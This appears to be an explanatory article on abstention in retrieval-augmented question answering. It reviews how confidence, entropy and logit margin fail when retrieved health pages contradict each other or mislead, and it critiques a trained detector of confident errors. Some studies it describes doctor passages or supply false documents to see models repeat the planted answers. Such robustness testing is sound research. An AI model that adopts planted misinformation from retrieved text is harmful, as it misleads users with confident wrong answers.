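# Conflict-aware abstention in retrieval-augmented question answering

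## Retrieved documents, conflict and the option not to answer

Conflict-aware abstention is a method for deciding whether a language model should answer a question or decline to answer. It is used in retrieval-augmented question answering, where a search supplies the model with documents before it answers. The method combines the model's own confidence with the output of a conflict detector, which scores how likely the documents are to contradict each other or to have misled the model.

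Developers add retrieval because training data stops at some date and a model's recall of facts is patchy. In a typical system, a search engine ranks pages for the question, and software splits the best ones into passages and adds a few of them to the prompt. The model then answers with access to these passages, whereas without retrieval it can use only what it learned in training. Retrieval often improves the answer, but the basic procedure doesn't check whether the passages are true or agree with each other.

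*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of health questions, pairs the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" with two web pages that disagree. The accepted answer is yes. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) reproduces the relevant lines. One writer recommends workouts because the right kinds raise HDL, the protective form of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The other writes that "exercise itself doesn't directly lower cholesterol", though it strengthens the heart. A careful reader could probably reconcile the two, since the second writer denies only a direct effect, but a model that may reply only yes or no has to choose one answer.

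### Missing, misleading and conflicting evidence

If the search returns only articles about how laboratories measure cholesterol, the evidence is missing because no page answers the question. If the search finds the second writer's page but not the first writer's, the evidence is misleading because it looks relevant and complete but supports the wrong answer. If the search returns both pages, the documents conflict, meaning that two or more of them support incompatible answers.

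A different kind of conflict, with the model's memory, arises when the documents support an answer other than the one the model gives without them. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered yes from memory when Han and colleagues asked it the cholesterol question, so the second page alone creates such a conflict for that model. This is not necessarily a fault, since correcting stale or mistaken memory is a large part of why anyone retrieves documents. A system that abstained at every conflict with memory would lose that benefit.

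Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, shows why missing and misleading evidence need separate treatment. For a test question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with "Anne Archer" in one passage and placed it among four others that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the context held too little information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% when it was misleading, and most of the answers based on misleading evidence repeated the planted name. This makes sense given the prompt's wording, since the doctored passage did contain enough information to answer the question.

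Setiawan's three models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. Even in the easier case, where the text held too little, the large models of the day (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

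Researchers tend to study conflict among retrieved documents separately from conflict between those documents and the model's memory. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), for instance, covers the first and leaves the second out of scope. A practical reason for the split is that software can compare documents before the model answers, whereas finding a conflict with memory requires some way to determine what the model would have answered without them. If the only retrieved page is misleading, the first kind of check has nothing to compare it with, and the second also misses the error if the model's memory contains the same mistake.

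### How often retrieved documents disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and asked people whether the results suggested more than one answer. The results did so for about a quarter of the questions. Setiawan cites this as about 25% of web-retrieved contexts containing conflicting information, but the figure is a share of questions, not contexts. The study did not estimate the chance that any one page conflicts with the others.

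Their test for conflict is also fairly loose. An annotator answers the question from each result alone, and if any two answers differ, the question counts as conflicting. Liu and colleagues chose this test over strict logical contradiction, reasoning that a passage with a merely plausible wrong answer can also confuse a model. *ConflictScore*, a later measure from Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), is stricter because it requires at least one document to support a given claim and at least one to contradict it. The quarter is also approximate because only one annotator judged each question. When a researcher on the team rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether there was a conflict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

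The conflicting questions had 2.47 different answers on average. At least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of these questions, so counting votes would often fail to produce a majority.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 logged answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. Sources conflicted in at least 54 cases (21%), and in 32 of these the answer did not acknowledge the conflict. The total could be higher because the audit did not check for conflict in another 112 answers, which had already failed a citation test, usually because several links led back to one origin. All 256 answers had passed Tencent's own correctness check, so an answer can be judged correct and still not tell the reader that its sources disagree. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked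 Perplexity, another commercial service, in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, it replied with an unqualified yes, although some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions such as severe allergies.

For ordinary factual questions put to a web search, then, a fifth to a quarter is a reasonable working figure. The share may be higher for health questions. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), a comparison that included four search engines, 50% to 70% of the search results for yes/no questions gave the correct answer and 10% to 15% gave a wrong one. If errors fell on pages independently, a list of ten results would include at least one wrong page between 65% and 80% of the time. Errors cluster on the harder questions, so the real share must be lower, but it could still be well above a quarter. Conflicts are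 less common in a curated source. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there.

Misinformation seems to cause few of these conflicts. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine the Google results for 458 questions. They found 115 cases of conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 of outdated information, and only 5 of misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to provoke disagreement, and they warn that this mix does not reflect what a search engine normally returns. Some of the conflicts were only apparent. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the short extracts in the search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates belonged to different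 events in the company's history. A system that passes only short extracts to the model can therefore create a conflict that is not in the full pages.

Retrieved evidence seems to conflict with a model's memory less often in practice than in the laboratory. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of a real claim and a piece of evidence, most of it from web searches. Half of the automatically retrieved evidence took no clear stance or was insufficient to settle the claim, so it could not conflict with what a model remembered. By contrast, in CounterFact, a synthetic dataset that researchers often use to study such conflict, 97% of the supporting evidence contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory. This difference affects how to read almost any result on the subject, because experiments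 with built-in conflict measure how a model behaves when a conflict is present, not how often a deployed system will encounter one.

### Confidence, entropy and logit margin

A system that is to hold back on some questions needs a number that is high for answers likely to be right and low for the rest. The cheapest source is the model's own output. Before a model produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it might produce next. Han and colleagues keep only the logits for YES and NO, written z(yes) and z(no), and turn them into two probabilities that sum to one:

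p(yes) = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)),  p(no) = 1 − p(yes)

They derive three signals from these. Confidence, c, is the probability of the answer the model chose, so with two options it is never below one half. Entropy, H, measures how evenly the probability is spread. The logit margin, m, is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the alternative:

c = max(p(yes), p(no))

H = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

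m = ln c − ln(1 − c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The margin is the difference between the two logits because the denominator cancels. If the model gives yes a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.9. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits, against a maximum of 1 bit for an even split. The margin is ln 9, or 2.20.

With two possible answers, confidence, margin and entropy each determine the other two. The margin rises with confidence, since c / (1 − c) does, and one can recover the confidence from it as c = 1 / (1 + e^−m). Entropy falls as confidence rises, because its slope with respect to c, log₂((1 − c) / c), is negative for every c above one half. Ranking yes/no answers by confidence, by margin, or from lowest to highest entropy therefore gives the same order, so comparing the three as ranking scores on such questions would show no difference. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023)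 notes this equivalence for a related problem, choosing which examples to label next, and *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) relies on it to implement only one of the three. Both papers define the margin as a difference of probabilities instead of logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged when there are two options.

With three or more options, confidence, margin and entropy can rank answers differently. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to the options for one question, and 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to those for another. The first set has higher confidence and a larger margin between the top two options, but the second has lower entropy (1.07 bits against 1.37) because one option has almost no probability. Confidence and margin can also give different rankings. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 give lower confidence than 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 but a much larger margin.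 For multiple-choice questions or free text, the choice of signal can therefore change which answers a system withholds.

Even for yes/no answers, one practical reason to keep the margin is that confidences are rounded. When Han and colleagues put the cholesterol question to Qwen3-8B with different combinations of the two pages, four of the five confidences printed as 1.000, although their margins were 9.44, 14.00, 16.64 and 27.63. The smallest of these margins gives the other answer a probability of about one in 12,600, and the largest about one in a trillion, but ranking by printed confidence would leave all four answers tied. The answer with the largest margin was wrong, and the model gave it when it had only the second writer's page. That margin may be an artefact, since 27.63 is the natural logarithm of a trillion, which suggests that the software sets a floor under very small probabilities.

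### Answering some questions and withholding others

Selective prediction lets a system decline some of its inputs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies it to identifying molecules. Each prediction gets a score, and the system commits to the prediction only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. It might then tell the user that it has no answer, or defer, which means passing the question to a person. Jürgens and colleagues keep the rejected prediction as a tentative candidate that an expert can examine. Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral.

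Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. The table below uses ten invented answers, ranked by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective accuracy of a system that answers every question down to that row and abstains on the rest.

| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
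| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.95 | no | 30% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.92 | yes | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.87 | yes | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.80 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.74 | no | 70% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.68 | yes | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.62 | no | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.56 | no | 100% | 60% |

Answering every question gives an accuracy of 60%. With a threshold of 0.85, the system gives five of the ten answers, four of them correct, so selective accuracy rises to 80% at 50% coverage. A stricter threshold that reduces coverage to 30% lowers selective accuracy to 67%, because the third most confident answer is wrong and only three answers remain.

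AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and if the correct answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A score that doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones would get 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

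Calibration error instead measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The usual procedure sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Han and colleagues use ten groups spanning equal ranges of confidence, but two groups are enough for ten answers. The top five answers have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.14. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.28. The calibration error is therefore 0.21.

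Good calibration and good ranking do not always occur together. Subtracting 0.21 from every confidence in the table would cut the calibration error to 0.07, but the order would stay the same, and so would the AUROC and every selective accuracy in the last column. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the largest of them, its plain confidence, is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain. But this result depends on probabilities that can be trusted for the case at hand, and they cannot be trusted when a model reads a misleading page and answers wrongly with a confidence of 0.95.

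Improving abstention in the table requires new information about the third answer. Suppose its documents contradicted each other, and a detector flagged the conflict and moved the answer to the bottom of the ranking. The five highest-ranked answers would then all be correct. Selective accuracy at 50% coverage would rise from 80% to 100%, and AUROC from 0.79 to 0.96, with no change to any of the model's answers.

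## How confidence behaves when health documents contradict each other

The confidently wrong answer in the table of ten was invented. To find out how often real pages lead to such answers, researchers need questions with known answers and, for each question, pages that support each side. Zhang and colleagues built HealthContradict for this purpose and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. They mostly studied whether models answered correctly. Han and colleagues then used the same pages to study confidence in a paper for BioNLP 2026, a workshop on biomedical language processing.

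### 920 pairs of pages from 81 questions

The questions come from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zhang and colleagues used its health misinformation exercises from 2019, 2021 and 2022, and left out the 2020 one because it focused on COVID-19. The questions are like those people type into a search engine, such as whether duct tape removes warts or whether copper bracelets reduce arthritis pain. Experts gave each question an accepted answer, backed by a credible page that cites scientific evidence. NIST assessors then judged what other web pages claimed about the treatment. Zhang and colleagues paired pages that support the accepted answer with pages that oppose it, using each page only once. This produced 920 pairs, covering 81 of the 130 original questions.

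The documents are ordinary web pages from 2012 to 2019, not medical literature. They average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000. The most frequent sources that Zhang and colleagues list include WebMD and Healthline, but also emfnews.org and cellphoneradiationtoday.com.

The 920 pairs cover 81 questions, so each question appears about eleven times on average. A model that sees no documents gets the same prompt each time a question appears, so any result for answers from memory is based on at most 81 distinct confidences. Pairs that share a question are also not independent, although the usual significance tests assume they are. The accepted answer is "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would be 73.5% accurate. Zhang and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose because real questions are often unbalanced.

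### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

Han and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B (a medical adaptation of Llama), Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model answered every question under five evidence conditions: no documents, only the correct page, only the incorrect page, both pages with the correct one first, and both pages with the incorrect one first. Two of the Qwen models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers switched this off so that the first word would be the answer, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to models that reason at length.

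The means over the six models are:

| Evidence condition | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct-only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect-only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct-first | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect-first | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 |

The correct page raises accuracy, and the incorrect page lowers it below that of a coin toss. Some of this drop comes from the prompt, which told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that follows this instruction will repeat the page's mistake. Models differ a good deal in how often they do this. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same test, the incorrect page overturned 58.7% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B had got right from memory, but only 31.9% of Meditron3-8B's.

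When the models were given both contradictory pages with the correct one first, they did about as well as with no documents. When the incorrect page came first, they did worse than the program that always prints NO. Accuracy averaged over the two orders was 77%, about five points lower than with no documents.

Judging by the shifts Han and colleagues report, mean confidence was only about 5 points lower with the incorrect page alone than with the correct page alone, while accuracy was 49 points lower. For Qwen3-4B, confidence fell by about 1 point and accuracy by 54. This gap is why calibration error is eight times as large with the incorrect page alone.

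Confidence has a large calibration error and also fails to rank the answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.477. A useful ranking would have made the calibration error tolerable. Wrong answers receive higher confidence than correct ones about 52% of the time, so discarding answers below a confidence threshold is slightly worse than discarding them at random. When Han and colleagues kept only the most confident quarter of answers in this condition, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average.

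Reversing the ranking to answer only where confidence is low would raise 0.477 to just 0.523, which is barely better than chance, and would lower the 0.813 of the correct-only condition to 0.187. A deployed system cannot identify which condition it is in, because that would require knowing which page is right.

The AUROC probably ends up near or below 0.5 because a page that states its claim clearly makes the model confident in that claim, and in the incorrect-only condition the claim is always wrong. The clearest pages therefore produce the most confident errors. The model answers correctly when it keeps its answer from memory despite the page, and in those cases one would expect the conflict between the two to pull the probability back towards the middle. On this account, confidence measures how strongly the model's inputs favour an answer, and a false page can favour one as strongly as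 a true page, so the problem is not noise in the confidence scores.

Lower confidence overall does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities stayed close to 1 whatever pages it was given, whereas Meditron3-8B's fell when it was given an incorrect page and spread out when it was given a contradictory pair. They describe this as the model adjusting its certainty to the factuality of the context. In the later experiment's incorrect-only condition, Meditron3-8B had the lowest calibration error of the six models, at 0.316, but its AUROC was 0.487. Its confidence was therefore lower on average but no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

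### Adding an opposed page

Han and colleagues also compared each model's certainty on a single page with its certainty after they added the opposing page. If confidence reflected contradiction, it should fall every time. These are the mean changes:

| Starting condition | After adding the other page | Logit margin | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-only | Correct-first | +1.15 | −0.015 | +0.006 |
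| Incorrect-only | Incorrect-first | −0.25 | +0.010 | −0.006 |
| Correct-only | Correct-first | −2.40 | +0.085 | −0.048 |
| Correct-only | Incorrect-first | −3.79 | +0.110 | −0.060 |

In the top row, most models become slightly more certain as the evidence goes from consistent to contradictory. Phi-4 and the three Qwen models show a larger margin and lower entropy, while Llama's margin falls a little and Meditron's stays about the same. Han and colleagues conclude that certainty often reflects which document dominates the answer rather than whether the documents disagree.

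Suppose that the answer from memory and each page add to the score for yes or no, and that the margin is the winning side's lead. With only the incorrect page, memory usually opposes it, since these models were right from memory about 82% of the time. The page often still wins, but by a smaller margin. If the correct page is added in front, it and memory together outweigh the incorrect page, perhaps by more than the incorrect page had been winning by, so the margin can grow even though the contradiction is greater. With only the correct page, memory and the page mostly agree, so adding an opposing page can only reduce the margin. This matches the bottom two rows, where the margin fell for every model.

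The evidence that certainty rose is modest. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B account for most of the gain in margin, and mean confidence rose by less than one point. The evidence that confidence did not fall is stronger. A system given only the contradictory pair has no earlier confidence score for comparison, and its average confidence with the correct page first is almost the same as with a single false page. Han and colleagues therefore train a separate detector to identify the confident errors.

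Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found a stronger version of the same pattern. They took questions comparing two treatments, and reports of the relevant clinical trials, and replaced the real treatment with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The models were allowed to answer "uncertain". Without the trial reports, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct spread its probability over several answers. With them, it put nearly all of the probability on one answer and almost none on "uncertain", and the distribution looked much the same for mustard gas as for a real drug. Other models whose probabilities they computed behaved similarly.

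### The cholesterol pages in two orders

The pages about exercise and cholesterol show how large this effect can be in a single case. The accepted answer is yes, and Han and colleagues report the following for Qwen3-8B. The odds follow from the margins.

| Evidence condition | Answer | Logit margin | Odds for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 16.64 | 17 million to 1 |
| Correct-only | Yes | 5.91 | 370 to 1 |
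| Incorrect-only | No | 27.63 | 1 trillion to 1 |
| Correct-first | Yes | 9.44 | 12,600 to 1 |
| Incorrect-first | No | 14.00 | 1.2 million to 1 |

The model answers yes at odds of more than ten thousand to one when the page recommending workouts comes first, and no at odds of more than a million to one when the two pages are swapped. A system that answered whenever confidence exceeded 0.99 would have answered in all five conditions and been wrong in two of them.

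The margin understates the change because it always refers to the chosen answer. The model's log-odds for yes fall from +9.44 to −14.00, a drop of more than 23. The margin only rises from 9.44 to 14.00, which looks like the same answer given with more certainty.

This case is atypical in other respects. The correct page alone lowered the margin from 16.64 to 5.91, and adding the opposed page after it raised the margin again, whereas on average an opposed page lowered it. The correct page may have lowered the margin because it discusses HDL and triglycerides without directly stating that exercise lowers cholesterol, at least in the lines quoted from it. If the model already strongly favored yes from memory, such indirect evidence might leave it less confident than no page would.

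The answer also does not always follow the first page. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Can cell phones cause cancer?", where the accepted answer is no. Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly when the correct page came first and correctly, with a probability of 0.58, when it came last. Meditron3-8B answered correctly in both orders but was more confident when the correct page came last (0.86 versus 0.62).

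### How often order changes the answer

Across all 920 pairs, swapping the order of the two pages changed an average of 18.6% of a model's answers, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2%. All six models that Han and colleagues tested were more accurate with the correct page first, by 11.1 points on average. Mean confidence differed by only 1.1 points between the two orders.

When there are only two possible answers, a flip means that the model was right in exactly one of the two orders. The flip rate and the accuracy gap together therefore determine how many flips went each way:

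| Model | Answers that flip | Right only with the correct page first | Right only with the correct page last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 231 | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 152 | 109 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 232 | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 154 | 140 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 152 | 146 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 105 | 62 | 43 |

When page order changes Qwen3-8B's answer, the model almost always follows whichever page comes first. About a third of Llama's flips go the other way, so its answers also seem to be unstable more generally. For Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six models, the accuracy gap of 2.1 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and Han and colleagues describe the model as much closer to treating the two orders symmetrically. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but page order still decided more than one answer in nine, and a user who got one of those answers would have no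 way of knowing it.

For the other five models, the p-values are below one in ten million. These are too small, because the tests treat 920 pairs as independent when they come from 81 questions. The effects for Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are so lopsided that they would very likely remain significant after correcting for this. That is less certain for Llama and Meditron.

The counts also suggest a simple safeguard, which is to ask the question with the documents in both orders and abstain if the answers differ. On these figures, such a system would answer about 81% of the contradictory pairs and be right on about 83% of those, compared with 77% if it answered every pair in an arbitrary order. The safeguard requires a second run of the model, and it doesn't help when the model is given a single misleading page, because there is no order to reverse.

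Earlier results on page order are more mixed than Han and colleagues suggest. They present the advantage of putting the correct page first as confirming the direction that earlier work had reported, but four of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better with the correct page last. BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B rose from 51.4% to 57.3%, a significant difference, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 66.0% to 68.5%. Llama-3.2-1B and Meditron3-8B improved by less than one point.

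Meditron3-8B is the most informative of these because both teams tested it on the same pages with the same wording. One team found a 0.2-point advantage to putting the correct page last, and the other found a 7.2-point advantage to putting it first. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with only the correct page also differed, at 70.0% in the earlier study and 82.8% in the later one. These differences may be because Han and colleagues wrapped each prompt in the format that chat models expect for a user's message, a step that Zhang and colleagues don't describe.

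In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, pairs of short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test, but the strength of the preference varied about fivefold with the wording alone. It was weaker when the two documents used different sentences, as real web pages do. In a direct comparison, labelling one document as an official guideline or a recent update had about four times as much influence as its position. The study covered only 13 word pairs and one model, but it suggests that the size of an order effect depends on both the model and the prompt, so it should not be quoted as a fixed property of the model.

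Memory may contribute too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon their initial answer when the evidence confirming it came first. In HealthContradict, the correct page is usually also the one that agrees with the model's memory, so the accuracy gap could come from a general preference for the first page or from a stronger effect of early confirmation. Splitting the results by whether the model was right from memory would help separate the two.

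### Larger and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI has long since replaced. GPT-4o scored 97.5% with the correct page, 64.5% with the incorrect page, 94.5% with both pages when the correct one came first, and 81.1% when it came second. This 13.4-point order gap was larger than that of most of the small models. The result is evidence against the idea that only small models show order effects, but it is too old to establish how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

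In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B a single false document on questions about health, psychology and economics. The questions were chosen so that all five models reliably answered them correctly without the document. With it, most of their multiple-choice answers followed the document, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answer more often than the others. Across all the datasets in the study, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. This test resembles the incorrect-only condition, but with much stronger models that already knew the correct answers. The researchers scored the responses and did not measure probabilities, so the study does not show whether the wrong answers were also the confident ones.

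*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it read highly plausible text that contradicted its knowledge. That drop is larger than the 40-point gap between the no-document and incorrect-only conditions for the six small models, though the questions were different. Size did not help much either in Mo and colleagues' experiment with bowling balls and mustard gas, which tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 points on average.

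There is less evidence on how document order affects recent models. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) asked models to label the kind of disagreement among search results, for example outdated information or differing opinions. Shuffling the results changed the label on 9.4% of queries for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and on 5.4% to 42.1% for eleven other models built for such decisions. These changes seldom affected accuracy, presumably because about as many labels became right as became wrong. Labelling a conflict is a different task from answering a health question, but given these results, it is unsafe to assume that document order has no effect on newer models.

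## A detector that predicts confident errors from uncertainty and text

Han and colleagues also used the text of the question and the documents to catch errors that they could not detect from confidence alone. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that an answer was confidently wrong, and used that probability as the conflict detector's score.

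### Building the detector

First, one language model answers all 920 items under one evidence condition, for instance Qwen3-8B with only the incorrect page. An answer gets the label 1 if it is wrong and the model's confidence was above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-8B's confident "no" to the cholesterol question gets a 1. The zeros include both correct answers and hesitant errors. For example, when Zhang and colleagues asked Meditron3-8B without documents whether coffee can help with weight loss, it answered no with a probability of 0.59, but the accepted answer is yes.

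The regression also needs a numerical description of each case, made up of the confidence, the entropy, the logit margin and numbers from sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a separate language model computes from a piece of text. Developers train that model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For example, HealthContradict asks whether copper bracelets reduce arthritis pain and whether magnetic wrist straps help with arthritis. The embeddings of these two questions should be close together, and the embedding of a question about HIV and sweat should be much further away. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but together they capture features such as topic, domain and type of question, according to Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

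Han and colleagues embed the question and the one or two documents in the prompt. They do not name the embedding model or explain how it handled long pages. Many such models process only the first few hundred words, so the detector's features may have covered little more than the opening of the longer web pages.

The regression multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, r:

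s = b + w₁c + w₂H + w₃m + u·q + v·d

r = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Here c, H and m are the confidence, entropy and margin, q and d are the embeddings of the question and the documents, and b is a constant. In u·q, each number in q is multiplied by its own weight in u, and the results are added. A sum of 0 gives an r of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training sets the weights to make r high for answers labelled 1 and low for answers labelled 0. For example, if questions about weight loss often lead to confident errors, training will increase the weights on the numbers that distinguish those questions, and another question on the subject will get a higher r. The same can happen with pages written in a particular style, such as sales copy.

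The researchers used 80% of the items for training and the other 20% for testing, which is 736 and 184 items. They trained a separate detector for each language model and each evidence condition, so the results for the two hardest conditions come from twelve detectors. The table shows the mean AUROC over the six models for separating correct answers from wrong ones:

| Evidence condition | Confidence | Detector | Variant trained on a drop in confidence |
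|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-only | 0.478 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Incorrect-first | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

An AUROC computed from 184 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Averaging over six models reduces this error less if all six were tested on the same items than if each was tested on different ones. The 0.24 gap in the incorrect-only condition is too large to be sampling noise, but the 0.07 gap in the incorrect-first condition is less certain.

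The AUROC of confidence alone also varied between models in the incorrect-first condition, from 0.586 for Phi-4 to 0.799 for Qwen3.5-9B. Confidence alone for Qwen3.5-9B therefore scored higher than the detectors' average, and the paper does not report whether the detector for that model improved on it.

The label's confidence cut-off of 0.7 seems to matter little. Han and colleagues also tried 0.6 and 0.8, and the detector still helped with abstention. For some models, the cut-off hardly changes the labels. Judging by its accuracy and calibration error, Qwen3-4B had a mean confidence of about 0.99 in the incorrect-only condition, so nearly all of its errors were confident.

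### The variant trained on a drop in confidence

The last column of the table comes from what the paper calls a cross-condition predictor. It uses the same inputs from the same condition as the main detector, and only the label differs. An answer is labeled 1 if the model's confidence is more than 0.3 lower than it was with the correct page alone, whether or not the answer is wrong. The researchers thought a large drop might mark the risky cases. Despite the predictor's name, they did not test whether a detector trained in one evidence condition works in another.

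No answer can be positive under both labels. The main label requires a confidence above 0.7, while the variant's label requires a drop of more than 0.3, which leaves confidence below 0.7 because it cannot exceed 1. The variant therefore learns to flag low-confidence answers, which plain confidence already does. This probably explains why its AUROC is close to that of confidence in the incorrect-only condition (0.460 against 0.478).

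Positive examples must also have been scarce for some models. Qwen3-4B's mean confidence was about 0.99, so at most about one answer in twenty could have had a confidence below 0.7. That leaves at most a few dozen positive examples for training. The poor result is good evidence that a drop in confidence is the wrong thing to predict, but it isn't evidence about whether a detector trained in one condition works in another.

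### Errors and contradictions

Nothing in the detector's training teaches it to recognize contradictory documents, although Han and colleagues describe it as a detector of evidence conflict. Each incorrect-only prompt contains a single document, so no other document can contradict it. Every incorrect-first prompt contains a contradictory pair. Because the presence of a contradiction does not vary within each condition, it cannot help predict which answers are wrong.

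The form of the regression also makes it hard to detect disagreement. Suppose one number in each document's embedding, s₁ for the first document and s₂ for the second, is +1 if the document supports yes and −1 if it supports no. To flag disagreement, the regression would need a weighted sum a·s₁ + b·s₂ + k that is positive for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and negative for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Adding the first two requirements gives k > 0, and adding the other two gives k < 0, so no choice of weights works. The regression would need an input that compares the documents, such as the similarity of their embeddings, and the paper does not describe one. By contrast, a positive label in *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues' measure, does mean that the documents disagree.

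The detector's task is easiest to see in the incorrect-only condition. There, the page always supports the wrong one of two possible answers, so the model errs exactly when it follows the page. The detector is therefore predicting whether this model will follow this page on this question. That could be useful, since some pages are more persuasive than others and a model is easier to persuade on some questions.

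But the researchers could train a detector for incorrect pages only because they already knew from NIST's assessors and the accepted answers which pages were incorrect. A deployed system does not know this, and if it did, it would not need to abstain. When its only page was wrong, it could give the opposite answer and always be right, and when the first of two pages was wrong, it could follow the second.

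Using the incorrect-only detector on ordinary prompts might even do harm. When the page is correct, following it gives the right answer, so a detector that has learned to treat persuasive pages as dangerous could assign the highest risk to good answers. This is an inference, but two simple experiments could test it. One would train a single detector on a mixture of prompts with correct and incorrect pages, without telling it which is which, and test it on a similar mixture. The other would apply the existing incorrect-only detector to the correct-only prompts. The paper reports neither, so the 0.718 result has been shown only for prompts where someone has already separated the correct pages from the incorrect ones.

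### Which inputs do the work

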